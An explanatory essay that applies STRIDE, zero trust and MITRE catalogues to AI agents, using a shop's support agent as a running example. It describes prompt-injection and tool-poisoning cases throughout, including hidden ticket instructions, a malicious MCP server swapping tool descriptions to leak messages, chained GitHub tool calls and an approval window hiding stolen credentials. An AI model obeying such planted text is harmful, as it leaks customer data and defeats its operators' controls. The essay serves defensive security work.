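# Threat modelling of AI agents with STRIDE, zero trust and MITRE ATT&amp;CK

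## What is a threat model, and what does an AI agent add to it?

A threat model is a structured description of a system, what could go wrong in it, and what its makers do about each threat. Security engineers developed the practice for programs that follow steps a programmer wrote. In an AI agent, a language model instead chooses the actions and carries them out through tools over several steps.

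Three frameworks are relevant to threat modelling for AI agents. STRIDE sorts threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Zero trust is the principle that no request should be trusted just because of where it comes from, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published an architecture for it. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour seen in real intrusions, and ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. STRIDE, zero trust and ATT&CK all predate agents built on language models, so it is not obvious that they fit such agents.

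### The four questions

Most threat modelling today works through four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", and the others ask what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did the job well. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces the questions to work at Microsoft and defends their exact wording. Many teams replace the first question with "What are we building?" Shostack objects that this draws them into reviewing the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change.

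A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it (sometimes by dropping a feature), passing it to someone else or accepting it. The residual risk is whatever can still go wrong once the chosen controls are in place.

For the fourth question, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, asks only whether the job was "good enough". Shostack thinks this wording is useful for beginners, but points out that nobody can easily say what good enough would be. Neither version of the question has an agreed measure. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues that teaches STRIDE, acknowledges this and also a gap in the method. An engineer can check every part of a system and still miss threats that appear only when the parts are joined, because the larger system may break an assumption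 that one part relied on. An agent is a new case of this joining, because it connects a language model, which works by continuing text, to a mailbox and a database.

### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines a process as something that receives, changes or redirects data, a store as something that holds data for a short or long time, and an outside party as anything beyond the team's direct control, such as a user. The team then draws trust boundaries across the flows to mark where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees.

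Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, because trust depends on the task. People trust a dentist to treat their teeth, for example, but not to change their spark plugs. An attacker on the far side of a boundary doesn't have to use the team's software or follow its protocols, so they advise the team to assume nothing about what happens there. They also suggest checking that every data store has a writer and a reader, and that a process sits between a person and the disk where their data is stored.

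### How an agent works

The example from here on is a support agent that answers a shop's customer tickets and can read customer records and send email. Suppose a customer writes that an order has not arrived.

1. The agent program assembles one long text. It contains the shop's standing instructions, the ticket, any help documents that seem relevant, notes from earlier work, and a list of tools with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each.
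2. The program sends this text to the language model. The model returns more text, which is either an answer or a tool call, meaning a request that the surrounding program run a function. Here the request is to read the customer's record.
3. The program checks the request and passes it to the tool server, which looks up the record.
4. The record comes back as text. The program adds it to everything it sent before and sends the whole to the model again.
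5. The model now proposes a second tool call, an email telling the customer where the parcel is. The loop runs on until the task is done, the budget runs out or the model refuses.

In steps 2 and 3, the model only selects a tool, and the application executes it, as Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* stresses. The model can therefore reach the database, or anything else outside it, only through a request that ordinary code can block, and most of the controls worth having belong at that point. The risk arises at step 4, because whatever the tools return goes into the same text as the shop's instructions.

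### Instructions and data in one channel

Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once had this problem. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the network. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate so that the database never treats them as commands. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and make no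 inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, mark outside text or scan it for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C doubts that anything will reduce the likelihood to zero.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, drawing on the experience of the AI company Perplexity. They argue that plain text functions as code in an agent because it steers which tools the program calls, and that a reviewer cannot inspect all of it beforehand because some does not exist until the agent is running.

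Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker gives the text to the agent themselves, and indirect when the text is in content the agent reads. In David C's example of indirect injection, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve them for interview. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware.

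An employee of the shop could inject text into the support agent directly, while a customer would do it indirectly, through a ticket. The agent's job is to do what customers ask, so legitimate tickets also contain instructions from strangers. "Please send the invoice to my new address" may be an honest request or the first step in a fraud. A filter that removed every instruction from the tickets would also remove the requests the agent is meant to handle.

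The damage an injection can do depends on the tools the model can call. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to all of them, and to treat the worst outcome as the possible damage. Security engineers call a model misused this way a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

### Memory and the Model Context Protocol

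Agent memory is text that the program saves and later feeds back to the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the conversation history, intermediate results and working notes as memory. The support agent's memory also lasts from one ticket to the next, so the agent can remember that a courier is on strike. An injection can persist in the same way. If the program saves a poisoned sentence as a note, the model reads it again while the agent is serving someone else. Li and colleagues point out that memory can also do harm without an attacker, because a wrong fact in it feeds into later decisions.

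The program also needs a common way to communicate with its tools. This is usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA) security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. Model Context Protocol (2026), from the protocol's maintainers, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits.

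The sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) matches the loop above. A client inside the agent program asks the server for its list of tools, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, often as plain text. The protocol has had no sessions since the July 2026 version, so a server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier, which the model has to repeat in the next call. Because the identifier passes through the model's text, the maintainers advise servers to check the caller's authorisation every time they receive it.

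Attackers can also manipulate an agent through tool descriptions, because the model reads those as well. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already had access to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The new description steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the agent.

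### The parts of the support agent

The support agent has two outside parties, the customer and an employee of the shop. Its three processes are the agent program, a language model hosted by an outside provider, and a tool server that the program reaches over MCP. Its four data stores hold tickets, help documents, agent memory and customer records. Nine flows connect these parts. The tool server offers two tools, one that reads a customer record and one that sends an email. In its basic form, the agent uses both without asking for approval.

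| No. | Flow | What it carries | Trust boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer to tickets | The customer's message | Customer |
| 2 | Tickets to agent program | The same message, on its way into the model's input | Outside text |
| 3 | Employee to and from agent program | Instructions in, reports out | Employee |
| 4 | Help documents to agent program | Shop policies and answers | None |
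| 5 | Agent memory to and from agent program | Notes from earlier tickets | None |
| 6 | Agent program to and from language model | The assembled text out, answers and tool calls back | Provider |
| 7 | Agent program to and from tool server | Tool calls out, results back | Tools |
| 8 | Tool server to and from customer records | Queries out, records back | None |
| 9 | Tool server to customer | Email | Customer |

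Anyone can be a customer, so the customer boundary needs little justification. The employee boundary is there because staff have narrower rights than the agent and because someone may steal an employee's account. Flow 2 crosses a boundary because strangers wrote the contents of the ticket store, and Dehghantanha places a boundary wherever outside content enters the model's input. A conventional diagram might show none there, since the shop owns both the ticket store and the agent program. The provider boundary is there because the shop does not run the model. A second reason is that Dehghantanha regards the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output the program must validate before acting on it. The last boundary protects the tool server, which holds the passwords to the records and the mail system.

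It is debatable whether flow 5 should cross a trust boundary. The drawing has no boundary there because the agent program writes its own memory. But a note in that memory may contain a customer's words from flow 2, which then return to the agent program without crossing a boundary.

The drawing departs from usual practice in two places. Microsoft would class a hosted model as an outside party, like any third-party service. Here it is a process, because an analyst using STRIDE checks a process against all six categories but an outside party against only two, and the model needs the fuller check. The drawing also leaves out some elements to save space, which breaks the rules of Hernan and colleagues. These are the web form between the customer and the ticket store, and the people who write the help documents and customer records. A shop modelling its own agent should add them, since anyone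 who can edit a help document can inject text through flow 4.

Li and colleagues list several kinds of possible attacker. A customer of the shop falls under external content providers. The list also includes suppliers of components (for the shop, the model's host and whoever wrote the tool server), attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to the devices on which staff use the agent.

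The diagram does not show the order of events. In conventional software, a reader can work out fairly well what will happen to a ticket from the diagram and the source code. For the support agent, they can learn from the diagram only what can happen. The model might read one record or forty before it sends an email, and it might take different steps for the same ticket on different days. Li and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to list the undesirable behaviours in advance, which a team must do to answer the second of the four questions.

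### What each framework contributes

Hidden text in a ticket could make the support agent email one customer's record to another. In STRIDE, this is information disclosure, a loss of confidentiality, and an analyst who goes through the diagram part by part should find it before an attacker does. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe the attacker's behaviour as tactics (the goal at each stage) and techniques (the ways of reaching it), so the team knows what to test and what to look for in its logs. Zero trust supplies the control, a check in front of the tool server that determines whether policy allows this agent to read this record, even when the request comes from a familiar sender.

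## What does STRIDE find in an agent, and what does it miss?

STRIDE dates from April 1999, when two Microsoft employees wrote *The threats to our products* for the company's internal journal (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999). They asked every product team to look for six types of threat while designing its product. They defined a threat as any event, intentional or not, that could harm the system. A vulnerability was a flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack was what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

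Security experts at the time tended to work out the threats themselves and then present their conclusions. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack recalls doing this in a paper on smart cards, and credits Kohnfelder and Garg as the first to structure the search for threats.

Each STRIDE category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), which Microsoft used to teach its developers, pairs each category with its property, as shown in the first three columns below. The last column shows which parts of a data-flow diagram a reviewer checks for each category.

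| Category | Property that fails | What happens | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone poses as another person, site or program | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone modifies data or code | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies having done something | Outside parties, processes, logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone sees information they have no right to see | Processes, stores, flows |
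| Denial of service | Availability | Users lose the service or get a worse one | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone gains abilities without permission | Processes |

### The per-element rule

Microsoft's teams at first asked about every category for every part of the diagram. *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* describes this as too improvised. The teams then noticed that some categories apply only to some types of element. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something, so spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. A data store has no privileges of its own, so elevation of privilege does not apply to it. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while all six categories apply to processes. Repudiation also applies to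 a store that holds logs, because an attacker may flood a log to hide what they did.

For the support agent, the rule gives 61 cells to check, each of them one category applied to one element:

- 2 outside parties × 2 categories = 4
- 3 processes × 6 categories = 18
- 4 data stores × 3 categories = 12
- 9 data flows × 3 categories = 27

The total depends on how the team draws the system. If the shop relied on the ticket store as its record of customer requests, the store would count as a log and the total would be 62. Five of the nine flows run in both directions, and drawing each direction as a separate arrow would instead give 76 cells. The total is a guide to how much checking there is to do, not to how safe the agent is.

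The rule also generalises from one company's bugs. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack traces it to two colleagues' unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities. The rule covers the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it. An empty cell therefore reflects what tended to go wrong in Microsoft's products before about 2008, which is weak evidence about agents.

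### One threat from each category

A forged tool server would be a case of spoofing. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, MCP did not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so clients trusted a server because of its web address or its location on the machine. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker lists a malicious server in a public registry under a plausible name and waits for developers to find it. If the shop installed such a server, its agent would send the attacker every customer lookup.

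Tampering could include poisoning the agent's memory, for example with a false note that customers of a certain courier get refunds without proof. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) describes how a false entry can reinforce itself. The agent acts on the entry, records its decision, and later reads that record as evidence that the entry was right.

As an example of repudiation, suppose an employee gets the agent to send an abusive email. The mail system's log shows only that the agent's account sent it. Unless the shop keeps other records, nobody can tell whether an employee asked for the email, a ticket triggered it or the model produced it unprompted, so the employee can deny involvement.

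The obvious information disclosure is a reply to one customer that contains another's address. This can happen without an attacker if the agent program leaves text from the previous ticket in the model's input.

A ticket can cause denial of service by setting off a long run of tool calls that never leads to an answer. The shop pays for each call to the model, so the attack may use up the shop's budget before it overloads any machine. Shen and colleagues call this "denial of wallet".

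Elevation of privilege occurs when the agent acts beyond the rights of the person it works for. An employee who is allowed to see orders but not payment details could ask the agent for both, and the tool server would return both because it checks only the agent's account. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg described this kind of confused deputy in servers that act without first taking on the user's identity.

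STRIDE works well for these six threats because each has a place in the diagram and breaks a property that the shop knows how to protect.

### Prompt injection fits several categories

Hidden text in a ticket can make the agent email another customer's record to the sender. This is information disclosure, but it fits other categories too. The text is disguised as an instruction from the shop, which resembles spoofing, and it changes what the agent does, which resembles tampering. The sender also gets to use the agent's access to customer records, which is elevation of privilege.

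Kohnfelder and Garg's descriptions leave it unclear whether a model following instructions in a ticket is a case of tampering or elevation of privilege. They define tampering to include getting a trusted program to modify data improperly. But elevation of privilege includes running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, which is close to what happens when a model follows such instructions.

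Later papers classify prompt injection in different ways. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) treats it as elevation of privilege. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a new category for it.

The choice of category matters because teams use it to choose a control. Hernan and colleagues present this link between categories and controls as one of STRIDE's advantages. The usual defence against tampering is a signature or another check that nobody has altered the data. The malicious ticket would pass that check, because it reaches the agent exactly as the customer wrote it and customers are allowed to write tickets. A team that classified the threat as elevation of privilege would be more likely to think of an authorisation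 check before the tool call, which could stop the email.

The closest match in the 1999 article is "privilege misuse", which is outside the six STRIDE categories. Kohnfelder and Garg included it in a short additional list of threats that software alone could not fully address. Their examples were an administrator who browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source while logged in with full rights. They thought policies and procedures would have to deal with this. The support agent does something similar whenever it opens a ticket.

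### The agent changes role

The per-element rule gives each part of the diagram a single type, but the agent program fits several. It is a service when an employee gives it a task, a user when it connects to the tool server, and a data path when it copies a customer's words into an email or a note. Narajala and Narayan similarly point out that an agent may act for a user, another agent or a system, and can end up with a user's permissions when it should not have them.

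The agent program is a process, so all six categories apply to it, but one cell has to cover several threats. Spoofing the agent program could mean that an attacker poses as the agent to the tool server, or that the agent acts in an employee's name when the employee asked for nothing. A reviewer who has written down one of these may well move on to the next cell without considering the other.

Agent memory has the opposite problem, because the rule assigns it too few threat categories. It is a data store, so a reviewer doesn't check it for elevation of privilege. But the model may treat a stored note as an instruction, and the program then carries out the resulting tool calls with the agent's full access. A reviewer can still record this threat against the agent program, but only if they consider memory when they review that program.

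### Permitted steps can add up to harm

The support agent may read any customer's record and email any customer, because its job requires both. If a ticket gets it to read Anna's record and email the contents to Ben, both tool calls are permitted, and the harm comes from combining them. A reviewer who checks the record store, the tool server and the outgoing email separately may find that each works as intended.

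Shen and colleagues report that attackers used such a chain in early 2025. The attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a developer's assistant read one of these files through an MCP tool, the text led it to use a second tool to extract data from private repositories.

Kohnfelder and Garg knew that attacks could have several steps, and they advised teams to find the weakest link and improve it. This works when at least one step exploits a flaw, but a chain of permitted calls may have no such step. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that a joined system can fail even when its parts do not, but they advised reviewers against spending too long on the follow-on consequences of a threat. That was sensible for a team with dozens of elements to review, but much of the danger from an agent is in those consequences.

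A team cannot realistically list every chain of tool calls. With only two tools, there are 32 possible sequences of five calls (2⁵), even before counting differences in whose record the agent reads or whom it emails. Narajala and Narayan include sequences of individually harmless operations as a threat under elevation of privilege, but a reviewer still has to work out which sequences are dangerous.

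### Some attacks work only some of the time

In conventional software, an attacker who finds the conditions that trigger a flaw can usually trigger it again. Hernan and colleagues therefore warn against dismissing a fault because it would occur by chance only once in a billion times. An attacker will set up those conditions on purpose. A language model, however, may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore the same text on the next. A team using STRIDE identifies threats and records what it has done about each one, but the method doesn't include a measure of how often a defence fails.

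An experiment by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz shows why the rate matters. They tested a chatbot, based on the small open model Llama-3-8b, that answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. They tried 50 adversarial prompts of five kinds, three times each, and two reviewers judged that about 80% of the 150 attempts succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after the researchers stripped markup from the retrieved documents and placed markers around each email to separate it from the chatbot's instructions. These figures must be rounded, since 15% of 150 is not a whole number, and a real attacker would adapt to the new defences.

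A team using STRIDE might now mark the threat as mitigated. But if each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten tickets has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting at least one through. A single attempt had the same chance before the defences were added.

### STRIDE as a prompt for finding threats

Defenders of STRIDE can reply that these objections expect too much of it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* describes the categories as "only rough classifications of threats". O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter from a threat modelling textbook, compares using them to an elicitation technique, a way of drawing out what people already know. In Hernan and colleagues' worked example, deleting an entry from a list of sales computers could count as either tampering or denial of service. They chose tampering and told readers not to worry too much about the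 terminology. They also did not mind if a team found the same threat twice.

On this view, it doesn't matter where the shop records prompt injection, as long as it does. This handles overlapping categories well, although a poor choice of category can still lead the team to choose the wrong control. It also handles changing roles fairly well, because a reviewer has several chances to notice each threat. It helps much less with chains and success rates. None of the 61 cells covers either, so a conscientious team could fill in every cell and still miss both.

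The reply also assumes that the team already has the relevant knowledge. Shostack thought it reasonable to assume that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in it in the previous few years, and he found that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them. The word "tampering" is unlikely to make someone with that background think of a polite sentence in a customer's ticket.

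Such a person needs examples. Shostack (2014) provides them for conventional software in *Threat Trees*, where each tree starts from one threat to one type of element. A new edition of the book, with "an AI World" in its subtitle, is due in January 2027. Meanwhile, several groups of researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI.

### Adaptations that mostly rename threats

Bandara and colleagues add a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. It includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and the subversion of an agent's reasoning. Their system, ASTRIDE, also automates the analysis. Three models that can interpret images each generate possible threats from a diagram, and OpenAI's language model gpt-oss combines these into one threat model.

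To train the image models, Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic diagrams labelled with threats and defences, and set aside a sixth for testing. They do not report how accurate the models were on the test diagrams. They provide only training curves, which they acknowledge show signs of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), and some example outputs. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call. Since such threats were among the training labels, the model may have learned little more than which terms to use. The evaluation therefore does not establish their conclusion that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate.

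The extra category, A, could still be a useful reminder, since a beginner who has to fill it in for the agent program will at least look up prompt injection. But most of what belongs under A already has a place in STRIDE. Context poisoning is a form of tampering, and an unsafe tool call is often elevation of privilege. Each original category also corresponds to a property the team can try to protect, but A does not, so it offers little guidance on what to do next.

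Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep the six categories but redefine them:

| Category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model service to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | Poisoning the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Losing the record of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources |
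| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

These are reasonable prompts for a company that trains its own models, but they suit the shop less well because it uses a model someone else trained. Two of the shop's most important threats, a poisoned note in memory and a customer record sent to the wrong person, no longer fit the definitions of tampering and information disclosure. The shop would probably find fewer of its threats with this table than with the original.

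STRIDE-AI also scores risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything below 6 is low. In the chatbot test, the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 4 × 5 = 20 to 2 × 5 = 10 with the defences in place. Plain STRIDE has no way to record partial success, and it is unclear whether this score does. The likelihood scale measures how much skill and equipment an attack requires, whereas the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not explain how a success rate of 15% becomes a likelihood of 2, and they acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

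### Adaptations that add threats

Narajala and Narayan's framework, ATFAA, lists nine threats to agents. They drew these from research published between 2023 and 2025 and from their own analysis of how agents work, then revised the list using comments from seven security and AI specialists. They describe the framework as mainly theoretical. All nine fit into STRIDE's six categories, which suggests that STRIDE doesn't need a seventh to cover agents.

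A reviewer working only from the 1999 definitions would still be unlikely to think of some of the nine threats. In one, an attacker gradually shifts an agent's goals by rewarding slightly wrong behaviour over many sessions. In another, the attacker targets the people who supervise the agent, generating so many trivial alerts and review requests that they miss the one that matters. Narajala and Narayan classify this as denial of service, and the shop would need to consider it if it ever required staff to approve the agent's emails.

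The SHIELD framework matches the threats with six defences: segmentation, heuristic monitoring, integrity verification, escalation control, logging immutability and decentralized oversight. The paper that proposes it does not test how well these defences work, and at least one of the matches is doubtful. SHIELD recommends integrity verification against poisoned memory, including cryptographic proof that nobody has altered a stored entry. That proof would still be valid if the agent itself wrote a false note after reading a malicious ticket, because nobody altered the note after it was stored.

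Shen and colleagues produced a longer list by working through MCP layer by layer and asking what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each one. They kept a threat only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. They mapped the remaining 38 threats to STRIDE, and 15 of them fell into more than one category, so overlap is common even outside prompt injection.

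Many of their entries are familiar problems in a new setting, such as a file tool that can be made to open files outside its folder. Others depend on how agents use tools. For example, an agent can chain harmless tools, as in the GitHub attack, or combine harmless facts from separate sources, such as someone's name, location and schedule, into private information. A team using STRIDE would have a category for each of these threats, but the method would not prompt the team to look for them.

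Shen and colleagues also compared the list with five security tools for MCP. They report that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their lists for the individual tools include only ten distinct threats. None of the five tools covers indirect prompt injection.

### A test of seven MCP clients

Huang and colleagues identify 57 threats across five components of an MCP system. They classify 22 as tampering, 16 as information disclosure, 7 as denial of service, 6 as spoofing, 5 as elevation of privilege and 1 as repudiation. They took the threats largely from earlier lists and then assigned the categories, so the counts reflect what those lists contained and don't show that tampering is the main danger to agents. Some of the assignments are also debatable. For example, they classify remote code execution as tampering, whereas Shostack's chart gives a remote user running commands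 as the classic example of elevation of privilege.

They then scored each threat with DREAD, another Microsoft method, which adds up ratings of up to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Prompt injection scored the maximum of 50, and tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, scored 46.5. Text leaking from one user's conversation into another's scored only 10, a low rating, although it would be one of the worst failures for the support agent.

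Shostack had earlier criticised DREAD for adding up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation. Huang and colleagues define their scales, but the definitions are odd. On the damage scale, they give "information disclosure" 5 points and the compromise of non-sensitive data about individuals 8.

Their practical test is more informative. They tried four types of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients, six of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions for malicious content before passing them to the model.

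Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Claude Desktop and Cline, two of the clients, show every parameter of a tool call, but the user has to scroll sideways to read the long ones. In one attack, the stolen credentials were in a parameter called "sidenote", outside the visible part of the window.

Huang and colleagues found that the same model gave different results in different clients, which shows that the ordinary software around a model affects whether an attack succeeds. Their experiment barely varied the model, so it cannot support their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. STRIDE could lead a reviewer to flag the data flow between the agent program and the tool server as open to tampering, but the reviewer would probably have to try out the approval window to discover that it hides part of the request.

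## What does zero trust check, and why can a hijacked agent pass?

Company networks used to rely on firewalls at the perimeter to keep strangers out, but an intruder who got past them could move around inside with little resistance. Remote work and cloud services then left many organisations with no single perimeter to defend. In 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the idea of relying less on network location when deciding what to trust, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

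Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a NIST guideline, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). They assume an attacker is already on the network, so the tool server should not automatically trust even a call from the shop's own agent program.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define a zero trust architecture by seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
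2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the fewest rights that the task needs. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It considers the requester's identity and the state of the software and device, and may also consider behaviour, time and place.
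5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and trusts none of them automatically.
6. It checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps checking while the access lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

The zero trust tenets are ideals that an organisation may not fully achieve. They exclude anonymous and consumer-facing processes because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers, although it may be able to apply some policies to registered customers. The tenets cover the tool calls made by the shop's agent, but mostly do not cover the strangers whose messages prompt those calls.

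### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer called Ben writes that his parcel is late, and the model proposes reading his record. The call has to go through a policy enforcement point, which the shop would put on flow 7, in front of the tool server. In a separate policy decision point, a policy engine decides whether to allow the call, and a policy administrator carries out the decision.

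1. The agent program sends the call with its credential, and the enforcement point intercepts it.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to the decision point over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries customer data.
3. The policy engine runs its trust algorithm, the procedure for granting, denying or revoking access, and logs the result.
4. If the engine grants access, the policy administrator issues any credential the session needs and configures the enforcement point to open the connection. Otherwise it has the enforcement point shut the connection down.
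5. The tool server looks up Ben's record and returns it. The enforcement point monitors the connection and eventually ends it.

The control plane keeps the architecture's own commands apart from the data. The model's input still has no such separation.

Rose and colleagues group the information that the trust algorithm uses into five inputs:

| Input | What it contains | For the call to read Ben's record |
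|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource and details of the requester | Ben's record, requested by an approved version of the agent program |
| Subject database | Known people and processes, with their privileges | The agent's account, which may read customer records |
| Asset database | The known state of each device, for comparison with its observed state | The agent's server, fully patched and unaltered |
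| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for access | A valid credential and an approved network location |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of current attacks and malware | No warning about this server or its software |

None of the five inputs contains the text of Ben's ticket.

Organisations can choose how to weight the inputs and how much history to consider. SecurityWeek explains that an algorithm that judges each request alone is fast but can miss attacks that stay within a user's permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent activity. It might stop an agent that usually reads one record per ticket and suddenly reads forty, but it would have little reason to stop one that reads a single wrong record.

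The position of the enforcement point also matters, because it can't apply any policy beyond that position. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport security checkpoint, past which passengers and staff mix freely and all have the same level of trust. They advise keeping the area behind the enforcement point as small as possible. For the shop, that area contains the tool server, the customer records and the mail system, so a harmful call that gets past the enforcement point may not be checked again.

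### What changes when the requester is an agent

SP 800-207 covers programs as well as people, so an agent can fit into the architecture as another requester. But it needs its own identity, because if it borrows an employee's login, the logs cannot show which of them acted. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) considers existing standards for agent identity, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which automates creating, updating and revoking identities across systems. The paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task.

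Credentials should also expire quickly. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, points out that someone who steals an access token needs no password and triggers no unusual login. If the token works for five minutes and only for Ben's ticket, the thief gains little. But a short lifetime does not help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent uses its own valid token.

Valenzuela recommends an enforcement point between every agent and its tools. Organisations can build it from existing gateways and identity platforms. The tool server must also refuse calls that arrive by any other route. Otherwise an attacker on the shop's network could bypass the gateway and call the server directly.

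Delegation requires a further change. When an employee asks the agent for a customer's payment details, the tool server needs to know both who is asking and which agent is acting for them. It can then allow only what both may do. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an essay on agents in large companies, extends this to agents that pass work to other agents. The second agent should receive a new, narrower grant for its part of the job, with the original purpose, source of authority and expiry time attached. In set notation, the limits are:

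rights of sub-agent ⊆ rights of agent for this task ⊆ (rights of user ∩ rights of agent)

This would stop employees from using the agent to view payment details they aren't allowed to see, but it would not settle every case. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether a user who is allowed to see each source should also be allowed to see the combined answer.

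The rule also depends on the agent acting for someone with known rights. When the support agent answers a ticket, no employee has asked it to do anything. The shop could treat the customer as the person delegating the work, with rights only to their own record, but it would have to build that arrangement itself.

### Guidance from Anthropic, NIST and NSA

Several organisations published zero trust guidance in 2026, some of it dealing more directly with agents than the rest. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide with three tiers of controls. Pomerium, which sells access software, describes the tiers in *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) as Foundation for small deployments, Enterprise for most organisations, and Advanced for places where a breach would have severe consequences. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced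 and Optimized, so "Advanced" can mean either the middle tier or the top one. The table uses Pomerium's names and some of the controls it lists.

| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens | Certificates, with each side proving its identity to the other | Identity keys in dedicated hardware |
| Permissions | Fixed roles, with refusal as the default | Rules that consider context, with temporary extra rights | A new decision at every action, and access that expires after the job |
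| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing, which protects data while a program uses it |
| Inputs and outputs | Format checks and pattern filters | Filters that look for attacks and consider meaning | Trained classifiers and human approval |

Even the lowest tier rules out permanent API keys, the passwords that programs use to call services. The guide argues that an attacker using a model to search code would find such keys early.

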